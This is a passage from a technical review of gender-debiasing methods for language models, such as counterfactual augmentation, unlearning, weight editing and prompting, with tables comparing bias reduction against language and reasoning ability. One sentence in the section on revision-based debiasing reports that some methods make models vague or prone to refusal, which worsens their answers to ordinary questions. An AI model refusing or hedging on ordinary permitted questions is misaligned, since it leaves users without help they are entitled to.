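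To estimate how common this is, Qian and colleagues had one expert relabel 125 rewritten examples, 25 from each of five GLUE tasks. The expert agreed with the original label in 116 cases. All nine disagreements were in the two tasks about questions, four in QNLI and five in QQP. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the QNLI cases to labels that were doubtful before the rewrite. The expert found no false labels in RTE or CoLA, the tasks that lost the most accuracy, so label damage is probably not the main cause of those losses. But with only 25 examples per task, a sample would contain no false labels about 7% of the time even if 10% of the task's labels were false.

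Perturbation is a particular risk for CoLA because a label of "ungrammatical" would become false if the perturber corrected the sentence's grammar. In one published example, the perturber corrected "prescence" to "presence" while changing the person's gender. The expert's sample contains no case where it corrected a sentence that CoLA labels as ungrammatical.

### Tasks where gender is evidence

In some tasks, the correct label depends on gender. Jin and colleagues quote a sentence pair from an existing dataset in which people rewrote sentences to change the label. The first sentence describes a woman talking on a cellphone by the ocean. The second is "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors", and the correct label is "contradiction". If "He" were "She", the second sentence would follow from the first. A classifier that had learned to ignore gender could not tell the two versions apart.

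Counterfactual augmentation need not cause this problem if it changes both sentences. A sentence about a man on a cellphone still contradicts one about "she", so the classifier can learn that the genders must match without linking either gender to a label. Qian and colleagues feed both sentences to the perturber as one text for this reason. The problem occurs when augmentation swaps only one sentence or misses a gendered word in the other.

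Consistent swapping does not help when the answer depends on facts about the world. The perturber's change from Queen Victoria to King Victor makes little difference to a sentiment classifier, but it can turn a true historical claim into a false one. Qian and colleagues therefore advise against using the method to detect misinformation.

Hate speech is a harder case because people disagree about how to define it. Some definitions cover only attacks on marginalised groups, so a hateful post about women may no longer count as hate speech when it is changed to be about men. In that case, keeping the label would be a mistake, and the fairscore would count a correct change of answer as bias. Under a definition that covers attacks on any gender, the label should stay the same. A developer has to choose between these definitions before generating counterfactuals, because the swap itself assumes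 one of them.

### Text that loses the evidence

A counterfactual can also have the right label but too little information to support it. Avitan and colleagues measured this by turning biographies into embeddings and back into text without changing gender. Training on these reconstructions instead of the originals lowered accuracy from 86.42% to 81.52% and narrowed the gender gap only from 14.27 to 13.69. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from reconstructing the text rather than from debiasing.

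A developer would not have detected this from perplexity. GPT-2 perplexity was 104.7 for the original biographies and 52.6 for the reconstructions, so the less informative text looked much more fluent. The model had simplified the biographies and altered details such as numbers and places. When the method also changed men to women, it often replaced "Dr." with "Ms." in biographies of doctors, which removed one of the best clues to the profession and added a stereotype.

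The Dutch counterfactuals contain cruder noise. "Iemand zwart maken", literally "to make someone black", is an idiom for discrediting a person. One method treated "black" as a reference to skin colour and produced "to make someone white", which is meaningless in Dutch. Another method changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina".

Keeping the original texts in the training data limits the harm from noisy text. When Avitan and colleagues trained classifiers on originals and counterfactuals together, accuracy was between 0.7 points lower and 0.2 points higher than with the originals alone. This was even though the counterfactuals had gone through the same lossy reconstruction that lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when reconstructed text replaced the originals.

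## How augmentation compares with other debiasing methods

Augmentation changes the text a model learns from, while other methods change the model's internal representations, weights, choice of words or instructions. These methods can also harm the model's performance, from barely at all to making it fail at simple reasoning. Most recent comparisons leave out augmentation, so it is hard to rank against the newer methods.

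### How the alternatives work

Two older methods remove gender from a model's representations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes the direction that a simple gender classifier relies on, then repeats this with a new classifier. SentenceDebias finds its directions from pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, which it makes by swapping words as CDA does. If $v$ is a gender direction of length 1, removing it from a representation $h$ gives

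$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the estimated gender direction distorts representations when that direction also encodes other information. In an invented example, each representation has two numbers, the first for gender (positive for female) and the second for hospital work. Because most nurses in the data were women, the method estimates the gender direction as (0.8, 0.6). Removing this direction moves the word "ward" from (0, 1), which has no gender component, to (−0.48, 0.64). The word loses over a third of its link with hospitals and gains a masculine association.

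Self-Debias works on the output. It prompts the model with a statement that the text discriminates by gender, identifies which words this makes more likely, and lowers their probability when the model writes the real continuation. This requires a second prediction at every step and can penalise the right word. It also doesn't reduce bias in a classifier built on the model's representations, because it leaves those unchanged.

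Dropout sets a random share of a model's internal values to zero during training. Webster and colleagues raised that share, on the theory that the interruptions keep a model from learning unwanted associations. The interruptions may also interfere with useful associations.

BiasEdit, a weight-editing method, trains small networks that calculate changes to a few of the model's weights. One loss favours equal probabilities for a stereotype and its opposite, and another favours unchanged predictions for neutral text. Task Vector editing is blunter. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on biased text and subtracts what changed:

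$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta)$$

The copy also learns other things from that text, such as how to write a fitting reply, and the subtraction works against those too.

Unlearning trains a model to give stereotyped text a lower probability. That objective alone does not preserve the rest of the model's language, so developers add losses that do. Activation steering changes internal values as the model runs, often by applying the projection formula above in one or more layers. Prompting only adds instructions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes or to check an answer for bias. It needs longer inputs and sometimes extra passes, and it works only as well as the model follows instructions.

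### The 2022 comparison on BERT and GPT-2

Meade and colleagues compared five of these methods, including CDA, in a survey published at the ACL conference in 2022. Later papers still use its code and results. The table gives the survey's results for gender, with pseudo-perplexity for BERT.

| Model | Method | SS | Perplexity | LMS | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.3 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
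| BERT | CDA | 59.6 | 4.1 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT | Dropout | 60.7 | 4.2 | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| BERT | INLP | 57.3 | 6.2 | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| BERT | Self-Debias | 59.3 | 5.5 | 84.1 | – |
| BERT | SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 | None | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 | Dropout | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 | INLP | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 | 73.1 |
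| GPT-2 | Self-Debias | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 | – |
| GPT-2 | SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

The methods that reduced bias most also made the models clearly worse at language modelling. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2 about halfway to a balanced stereotype score but more than doubled its perplexity. INLP reduced BERT's bias most and raised its pseudo-perplexity by 38%. Meade and colleagues concluded that better bias scores often come with worse language modelling, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has worked. GLUE scores changed little, by at most 1.5 points.

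They judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved the stereotype scores for gender, race and religion in both models with little harm to language modeling. GPT-2's perplexity rose by about 1.0 for each point that Self-Debias took off its stereotype score, compared with 5.0 for INLP and 5.4 for SentenceDebias. INLP did better on LMS, raising GPT-2's score slightly while Self-Debias lowered it by 1.9 points.

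CDA did poorly here, lowering BERT's stereotype score by only 0.7 points and raising GPT-2's by 1.4. The dropout results suggest that the swaps had little to do with the changes in GPT-2. Both methods trained the model further on Wikipedia sentences, but only CDA swapped words. The two versions of GPT-2 still had similar perplexities, language modelling scores and stereotype scores. Both also raised the average effect size from 0.11 to 0.48 on SEAT, a version of the WEAT test for whole sentences. Dropout is an imperfect control, since it changes the training in another way, but the results fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning itself can cause most of the damage.

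### Unlearning compared with weight editing

BiasUnlearn, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, combines three losses. The forgetting loss lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences. If $r$ is a sentence's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, this loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

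With $\beta = 1$, the loss for forgetting a stereotyped sentence starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.19 when the sentence is a tenth as likely as before, after which it can fall only slightly further. Simpler unlearning methods reward the model without limit for making a sentence less likely, which can ruin the model. A second loss trains the model on anti-stereotyped sentences, and a third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. If the stereotype score for one type of bias drops below 50, the program swaps the sentences to forget with those to learn.

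Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with BiasEdit, Self-Debias and a method they call CDA. Each cell gives the stereotype score for gender, then the change in LMS across all types of bias.

| Method | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 / – | 65.3 / – | 69.8 / – | 75.3 / – |
| "CDA" | 63.7 / +3.0 | 67.1 / +3.6 | 52.0 / +1.7 | 69.1 / +4.3 |
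| Self-Debias | 59.6 / −3.3 | 65.1 / −3.3 | 62.2 / −33.0 | 64.7 / −35.8 |
| BiasEdit | 49.4 / −2.6 | 52.6 / −3.1 | 46.7 / −13.6 | 44.7 / −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 52.4 / −0.2 | 53.9 / −0.3 | 51.4 / −1.4 | 54.7 / −0.4 |

BiasEdit came closer to a balanced gender score than BiasUnlearn on both GPT-2 models, so BiasUnlearn's main advantage is that it damages the model less. That advantage is small on GPT-2 and very large on Mistral and Llama.

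The CDA row is weak evidence about the effects of swapping words. To treat gender, profession, race and religion together, Liu and colleagues trained this version on StereoSet's own anti-stereotyped sentences. Its LMS rose on every model, probably because the training text resembled the test, and they interpret the rise as overfitting. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, whose sentences differ from StereoSet's, it made no real difference to GPT-2's score and moved Llama-3-8B's from 60.3 to 40.1, well past the balanced score of 50.

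BiasUnlearn also trained on StereoSet sentences, though not the ones in the test. Its balance on StereoSet may be partly built in, because the program swaps the two sets based on scores on a development set, and Liu and colleagues also used StereoSet's development set as their test. On CrowS-Pairs, a more independent check, BiasUnlearn's gender scores were between 49.6 and 53.0, compared with 59.2 to 63.0 for the untreated models.

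The method does little damage to GPT-2 large's language modeling because two other losses accompany its forgetting objective. After 1,000 training steps, the full method had an LMS of 93.0. Removing the loss that teaches anti-stereotyped sentences lowered LMS to 57.7, and removing the one that protects unrelated text lowered it to 88.2.

BiasUnlearn did not lower any F1 score by more than 0.03 across six language tasks on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama. Conversation scores fell by 0.11 and 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Liu and colleagues did not test the other debiasing methods on these tasks.

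### General ability after debiasing

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured both bias and general ability in models that answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on anti-stereotyped replies is the closest of its methods to augmentation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model both a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped reply and trains it to prefer the anti-stereotyped one. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

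The bias benchmarks are BBQ's ambiguous questions and FairMT-Bench, a set of five-turn conversations. Both bias columns show the percentage of unbiased replies. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and COPA tests common-sense reasoning about cause and effect. The figures are averages over four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench | Change on BoolQ | Change on COPA |
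|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 68.9 | – | – |
| SFT | 56.0 | 73.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 73.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 44.2 | 59.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Task Vector | 82.8 | 74.5 | −14.9 | −24.0 |

In conversation, SFT and DPO reduced bias almost as much as Task Vector editing, with practically no damage to the models. The trade-off looks steeper on BBQ alone, where only Task Vector editing reduced bias much, and it badly damaged the models. BBQ may also make a damaged model look less biased than it is, because a reply that doesn't choose between the two people counts as unbiased. It is also unclear what the Task Vector copies learned, since the paper describes their training replies as stereotyped in one place and anti-stereotyped in another.

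Prompting beat training in most cases. Asking the same four models to reason step by step raised the average to 81.2 on BBQ and 95.1 on FairMT-Bench. But Xu and colleagues tested general ability only for the trained models, so these results don't show whether prompting reduces it. One prompting method, which has the model rewrite the question before answering, sometimes changed the question's meaning. In the long conversations, 3.8% of its replies no longer matched what the user had asked.

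In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning across a wider range of methods. Their own method, KnowBias, is based on the idea that a model can identify a belief as biased and still give answers that reflect it. They ask the model yes/no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race has better problem-solving skills. Using as few as 45 questions, they find the neurons that contribute most to the correct answers, then multiply those neurons' activity by a fixed factor whenever the model runs.

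The table averages results over the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The rank is each method's place among eight on gender bias, where 1 is best. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over four tests of reasoning and science questions. For methods with a separate version for each type of bias, the table shows the gender version.

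| Method | What it does | Gender bias rank | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBias | Strengthens neurons | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| PEFT | Fine-tunes a few parameters | 3.7 | −19.1 |
| Self-Debiasing | Prompts the model to revise | 3.9 | −10.9 |
| BiasEdit | Edits weights | 4.3 | −23.9 |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tunes on written reasoning | 4.9 | −6.5 |
| LFTF | Fine-tunes selected parts | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| CRISPR | Switches neurons off | 5.5 | −1.9 |
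| FairSteer | Steers activations | 6.5 | +0.3 |

Apart from KnowBias, the methods show a trade-off between debiasing and accuracy. The three that reduced gender bias least lost at most 1.9 points of accuracy, while the other four lost between 6.5 and 23.9. Some of the edited models may have stopped answering properly, since the smallest Llama model scored 31% on COPA after BiasEdit, where guessing between the two options would give 50%.

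KnowBias reduced bias the most, with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on the smallest Llama model but fell by 2.5 points on Qwen and 2.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

Pan and colleagues argue that other methods reduce a model's ability because they suppress neurons or weights that the model also needs for other tasks. Their results for gender support this only weakly. CRISPR, which switches off neurons linked to bias, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.1 points, less than KnowBias did. CRISPR's versions for race and religion fit the argument better, lowering the same model's score by 6.9 and 5.1 points.

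### Teaching a model to revise its answers

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists use to help people break habits of prejudice. In one of them, the model identifies a stereotype, names someone who contradicts it, and adds concrete details about that person. For the claim that women are too emotional to lead, the paper's example is Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Like augmentation, this technique uses a counterexample to weaken an association, but it introduces the counterexample when the model answers.

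They applied these techniques through examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and a second pass in which the model revises its own answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two versions with revision ranked best on average across five bias tests, ahead of eleven existing methods. The best combination had an average bias score of 2%, where zero is unbiased, and 90% accuracy on reasoning. Some rival methods had similarly low bias but much lower accuracy. Raj and colleagues suggest that those methods make a model vague or prone to refusal, which also worsens its answers to ordinary questions.

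Fine-tuning alone reduced bias only modestly, so most of the benefit depends on the extra pass each time someone uses the model. The lead over other methods was also smaller on the 70-billion-parameter model. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. They did not test dialogue or multi-step reasoning. They compared their method with eleven others but not with KnowBias, although the two papers share several authors.

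### Effects on other biases

A developer who reduces gender bias may change racial or religious bias without noticing. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested for this in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tried BiasEdit, prompting and two kinds of activation steering. Each of their 160 experiments targeted one type of bias (gender, profession, race or religion), and they then tested the model for all four on StereoSet, which gave 640 measurements.

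Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved results on the targeted bias as measured by ICAT, which combines stereotype score and language ability. ICAT fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements on other biases. For example, methods aimed at racial bias lowered ICAT for profession bias by 3.2 points on average. Some side effects were beneficial, but one of the three largest apparent benefits came with a drop of more than 20% in the language modeling score (LMS).

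Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement. A model learns about religion from text that also discusses ethnicity, work and gender roles, so changing one of these concepts disturbs the others. In the invented "ward" example, removing a badly estimated direction similarly gives a neutral word a new association.

Chand and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about methods that work well. A method with no consistent effect would lower the stereotype score about half the time, but the steering methods lowered it for the targeted bias in only 35% and 42.5% of runs, and prompting did so in 45%. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, but its results varied widely between models. The researchers edited the same layer in every model, although the best layer may differ, and steered at a single fixed strength. The test had only 78 items on religion, so one changed answer moves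 that score by 1.3 points. Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions, and the researchers accept that the small sample may have exaggerated them.

In other experiments, reducing one bias helped with others. When Pan and colleagues chose neurons using only questions about gender, ICAT on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 70.0 to 84.0 for gender, from 74.9 to 78.4 for race and from 62.0 to 68.8 for religion. Raj and colleagues found that techniques learned from gender examples reduced other biases by up to 14.8 percentage points. In BiasFreeBench, DPO trained only on gender worked about as well as DPO trained on every type of bias. A method that teaches a general habit of avoiding stereotypes may carry over better than one that removes a single direction, but no experiment here compares the two with everything else held the same.

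None of these experiments tests whether swapping gendered words affects racial or religious bias. A perfect swap would not change words about race or religion, but the further training could still change what the model associates with them.

### A method that reports gains on both sides

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues do include CDA in their comparison in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (May 2025). Their method trains a model to summarise Reddit posts using good and bad versions of each summary. The good versions come from translating a summary into another language and back. The bad ones contain wrong names or numbers, toxic language or text in which a model had little confidence. The model learns both to predict the next word and to keep its representations of good and bad summaries apart.

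The table shows the toxicity of the summaries, where lower is better, and then their faithfulness to the original post, where higher is better.

| Model | Untreated | CDA (gender) | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.048 / 0.118 | 0.007 / 0.061 | 0.041 / 0.136 |
| Phi-2 | 0.067 / 0.044 | 0.018 / 0.035 | 0.053 / 0.239 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 / 0.040 | 0.021 / 0.035 | 0.068 / 0.325 |

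The contrastive method reduced toxicity by 15% to 21% and made the summaries more faithful on all three models. CDA reduced toxicity by 73% to 85% but made the summaries less faithful. Faithfulness fell by almost half on GPT-2 but only very slightly on Llama-2.

Much of the contrastive method's gain in faithfulness may come from training on summarisation rather than from the contrastive loss. The method trained its models on 18,000 posts with summaries, while the untreated models had no such training and were very poor at summarising. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the same summaries without the contrastive loss, so it does not separate the two effects. Toxicity is also a different problem from gender stereotyping, since a polite summary can still refer to a nurse as a woman by default.

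Korkmaz and colleagues also tested how CDA affected knowledge, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gender CDA lowered Phi-2's accuracy in all seven of the non-quantitative subject groups they list, with the largest drop, 5.1 points, in psychology. It raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy in four of the seven groups and lowered it slightly in the rest. On a separate test of truthfulness, CDA lowered scores by 5.5 points for Phi-2 and 4.9 for Llama-2. Extra dropout also lowered these scores, by 2.5 and 1.8 points respectively, so the swaps may not explain the whole loss.

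### Whether a cost is unavoidable

The main argument that debiasing generally harms performance is that models store gender together with other information. If a model uses the same neurons and directions to represent both gender and hospitals, no method can remove the gender information without disturbing the information about hospitals. In Pan and colleagues' table, stronger debiasing mostly came with larger losses, as this argument would predict.

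Chand and colleagues take their title from Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem that an algorithm's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. They use the theorem as a way of thinking about trade-offs. It does not prove that debiasing must make a model worse in other ways, because it averages over all possible problems, including many that nobody would want a language model to solve.

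The opposing view is that the large losses come from crude interventions. The most direct evidence for this is BiasUnlearn, which did negligible harm to GPT-2 large until Liu and colleagues removed one protective loss term, when the harm became severe. They also learned a debiasing correction on the base versions of Mistral and Llama and loaded it into the instruction-tuned versions. Overall stereotype scores fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama, while LMS fell by 0.02 and 1.2 points. If gender and general ability were inseparable, a correction learned on one model would probably have done more damage in another.

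The two views are partly about different kinds of loss. Some loss in predicting ordinary, skewed text is hard to avoid. But a model does not need to associate nurses with women to answer a science question, so drops of 15 or 20 points in reasoning scores are a sign that the method has damaged something else. The best recent results show that such drops can be avoided on particular tests, though they do not rule out losses on tasks that nobody measured.

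Debiasing does not consistently do less damage to larger models. Chand and colleagues found that language ability generally fell more in smaller models, and Korkmaz and colleagues also report less damage in larger ones. But Liu and colleagues found that BiasEdit and Self-Debias did far more damage to Mistral and Llama than to the much smaller GPT-2 models.

### What the comparisons leave open

Only three of the seven comparisons include CDA, and one of those does not use word swaps.

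| Comparison | Does it include CDA? | Measures of bias | Measures of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and colleagues | Yes | SEAT, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity, LMS, GLUE |
| Liu and colleagues | In name, using anti-stereotyped sentences | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | LMS |
| Korkmaz and colleagues | Yes | Toxicity | Truthfulness, knowledge, faithfulness |
| Xu and colleagues | No, but SFT is similar | BBQ, FairMT-Bench | Reading, reasoning, truthfulness |
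| Chand and colleagues | No | StereoSet | LMS |
| Pan and colleagues | No | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet | Reasoning and science questions |
| Raj and colleagues | No | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two pronoun tests | Reasoning and science questions |

The results therefore cannot be combined into one ranking. Self-Debias was the best method in Meade and colleagues' survey, where it lowered GPT-2's LMS by 1.9 points, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it lowered LMS by 33 points or more on Mistral and Llama. The Self-Debiasing in Pan and colleagues' table is a different method with a similar name. Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and they do not show how much bias remains. Parihar and colleagues' table for Context-CDA has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes rows from another test procedure.

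The largest gap is that no study here trains one modern model on well-made gender swaps and a copy of it on unswapped text, then compares both with BiasUnlearn, KnowBias or guided revision. The newer methods have clearly better results than the CDA in the 2022 survey, but that CDA used a simple word list, and its further training seems to have caused most of the changes in GPT-2.

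## Measuring the trade-off and choosing a setting

Developers have to rank ways of making and using counterfactuals by their scores, but the usual scores can give the wrong ranking because of how researchers calculate them or because the test sets are too small.

### Fluency and transfer accuracy

Perplexity depends on the language model that computes it. In 2023, Tokpo and Calders reported a perplexity of 56.6 for their original biographies, using a compressed GPT-2. In 2024, they reported 41.0, using GPT-2. The samples may also have differed, but comparing the raw scores would suggest a large gain in fluency that never happened. Percentage changes are more consistent. Word swapping raised perplexity on biographies by 5.7% in the first paper and 6.1% in the second, and on online comments by 8.7% and 9.6%. Comparing each counterfactual with its own original, using the same model for both,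 is therefore safer.

Even then, the lowest perplexity is not necessarily the best, because a correct swap that contradicts a stereotype also raises perplexity. If a language model assigns "she" seven times the probability of "he" after "the nurse said", replacing "she" with "he" adds log 7, or 1.95, to the total loss, which raises the perplexity of a 60-token text by 3.3%.

Rewriting can also lower perplexity. FairFlowV2's biographies and comments scored below the human originals, probably because BART replaces typing errors and unusual wording with more common text. The 2023 generator changed a cookbook's title from "Eat This Again" to "Eat That Again", and turned "trying new things" into "to explore new things and trying new things". Perplexity does not reveal these changes, which have nothing to do with gender, but counting the altered words that carry no gender would.

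Perplexity can also be lower for a swap that leaves some gendered words unchanged. On the 2023 comments, perplexity was 104.6 when names were not swapped and 109.5 when they were, but leaving names unswapped resulted in a higher TPRD (0.047 instead of 0.021).

Transfer accuracy should reveal incomplete swaps, but it can miss them if the grading classifier misses the same failures as the filter, as may have happened to a lesser degree with MBCDA. Suppose 100 of 1,000 counterfactuals have kept their original gender, and a filter removes 80 of them. The remaining 920 texts include 20 failures, or 2.2%. A grader that misses the same failures as the filter would detect none of them. A grader that also misses a fifth of failures, but independently of the filter, would detect about 16. Training the grader and the filter on different data would reduce the risk.

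### WEAT and ICAT

The target WEAT score is zero, so sorting a table from lowest to highest can put an overcorrected model first. On the 2023 comments, substitution (−0.042) would rank first, although MBCDA (−0.015) is closer to zero and two-sided word swapping (0.043) is about as far from zero as substitution.

Taking the absolute value of the final score fixes the ranking but hides the direction of any remaining bias. It also misses biases that cancelled out in the average. If one occupation leans female by 0.3 and another leans male by 0.3, the average is zero. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking the absolute value for each occupation before averaging. Reporting this average with each occupation's signed value is most informative.

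ICAT can rise while a model gets much worse at language. This happened to GPT-2 after plain CDA in the experiments by Parihar and colleagues, because the stereotype score improved enough to outweigh the drop in LMS. For a model with a stereotype score above 50, a one-point improvement in that score makes up for a loss in LMS of roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{LMS}}{100-\mathrm{SS}}$$

For GPT-2 before treatment, this is 77.5 / 36.8, or about 2.1 points. LMS could have fallen to 66.9 before ICAT dropped below its pre-treatment value.

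The effect is more extreme for BiasEdit on Llama-3-8B. In tests by Liu and colleagues, BiasEdit brought the gender stereotype score much closer to 50 but lowered LMS by 26.1 points. If LMS fell as much on the gender items as on the whole test, ICAT for gender would still rise for any starting LMS above about 58. Reports therefore need to give the stereotype score and LMS together, with or without ICAT.

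### Why intrinsic scores may not predict decisions

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether developers can safely measure only the bias inside a model, which takes less work than measuring bias on the task. They made word embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. For each version, they measured bias in the embeddings with WEAT, trained a system for coreference or hate speech detection on them, and measured the system's gap in precision and recall between groups.

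WEAT had no consistent relationship with the gaps across the hundreds of models trained. In English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps for word2vec embeddings and none for fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was positive after changes to the finished embeddings and negative after changes to the training text. In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no positive correlation for gender bias.

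Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different stereotypes. The standard WEAT lists measure, for example, whether mathematics is closer to male words and art to female ones, while the coreference test measures stereotypes about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with 45 sets of embeddings and took the WEAT words from the task. The correlation with bias in coreference was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. They also used the words from the task to vary the bias in the embeddings, so the higher correlations do not come from better measurement alone.

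Matching the words did not help much with hate speech, where correlations for gender stayed between −0.14 and 0.33. Even in coreference, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced an F1 gap of around 0.1.

Studies of BERT-like models also show that the choice of data matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure tracked bias in decisions when both were calculated on the same dataset, but the relationship almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure was calculated on a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares five language models on Bias in Bios and finds that a variant of WEAT tracks the results closely and CrowS-Pairs less closely.

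### Bias that the scores no longer show

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) followed BERT-large and three debiased versions of it through fine-tuning. One was Webster and colleagues' model trained on counterfactuals, another used SentenceDebias, and the third used Context-debias, which retrains the model so that the embeddings of words such as "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words.

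They measured intrinsic bias with SEAT and with the log probability bias score (LPBS), which compares how much a profession changes the model's probabilities for male and female words. They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell male words from female words by their embeddings. They then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. They fine-tuned each model to identify professions in Bias in Bios, using ten splits of the data.

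| Treatment of BERT | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence (0 to 0.5) | TPRD after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.135 ± 0.03 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 | 0.132 ± 0.02 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.140 ± 0.03 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 | 0.132 ± 0.02 |

SEAT and LPBS give conflicting results for two of the three treatments. Context-debias looks excellent on SEAT but harmful on LPBS, while SentenceDebias looks useless on SEAT but effective on LPBS. TPRD barely changes under any of the three treatments.

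The probe results suggest one reason. After SentenceDebias, the probe's confidence fell by nine tenths, but it still predicted the stereotyped gender of a word almost as often as before. The association was weaker but still detectable, and fine-tuning can amplify a weak signal that helps with the task. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Context-debias made gender much harder for the probe to detect and TPRD still did not improve. The biographies used for fine-tuning were also skewed, so the classifiers may have learned the bias again from them. The experiment does not distinguish bias that remained after debiasing from bias learned during fine-tuning.

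Swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data lowered TPRD from 0.135 to 0.122, and doing so with the CDA-trained model lowered it to 0.116. Tokpo and colleagues recommend this combination, but all these figures have margins of 0.02 or more and overlap. The swapped fine-tuning data had a much clearer effect on another measure, the average change in the classifier's probability for the correct answer when the gender of a test biography is swapped. That average fell from 0.051 to 0.008.

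A classifier can therefore almost ignore gendered words and still have a TPRD of 0.12. The remaining gap presumably comes from differences the swap doesn't remove, such as how people describe men's and women's work. Testing a classifier only on swapped copies of the same text would not detect this gap.

### Evidence from larger models

Some recent results are more favourable to intrinsic measures. Sivakumar and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, once from the model's raw word probabilities and once from its answers to prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

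The close agreement is unsurprising because the weights, sentences and measure were the same, and it applies to the pattern of bias, not its size. Prompting Llama 3 70B without examples cut its average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, so the raw probabilities showed which jobs the model stereotyped but overstated how strongly it did so in its answers.

An association may hardly affect a model's decisions when the task supplies other evidence. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames and social class, not gender. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely than common ones to indicate high status, yet scored otherwise identical applicants almost equally. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the true value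 could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The Gemini result does show that a strong association need not change a decision.

Changing a model's intrinsic bias and measuring the effect on its decisions is a more direct test than correlation. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, using Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 on datasets about credit, employment and income. Their method narrows the gap between the probabilities a model gives to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who struggles to repay loans. They report that decisions became fairer in most settings, and improved further when they added CDA on the task's own data. Reducing intrinsic bias can evidently help, but these results do not make it safe to skip measuring decisions.

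### How large a gap chance can produce

TPRD measures decisions directly, but it is often imprecise because it uses only the positive cases. If a classifier finds a share $p_a$ of the $n_a$ positive cases in one group and $p_{a'}$ of the $n_{a'}$ in the other, the standard error of the gap is

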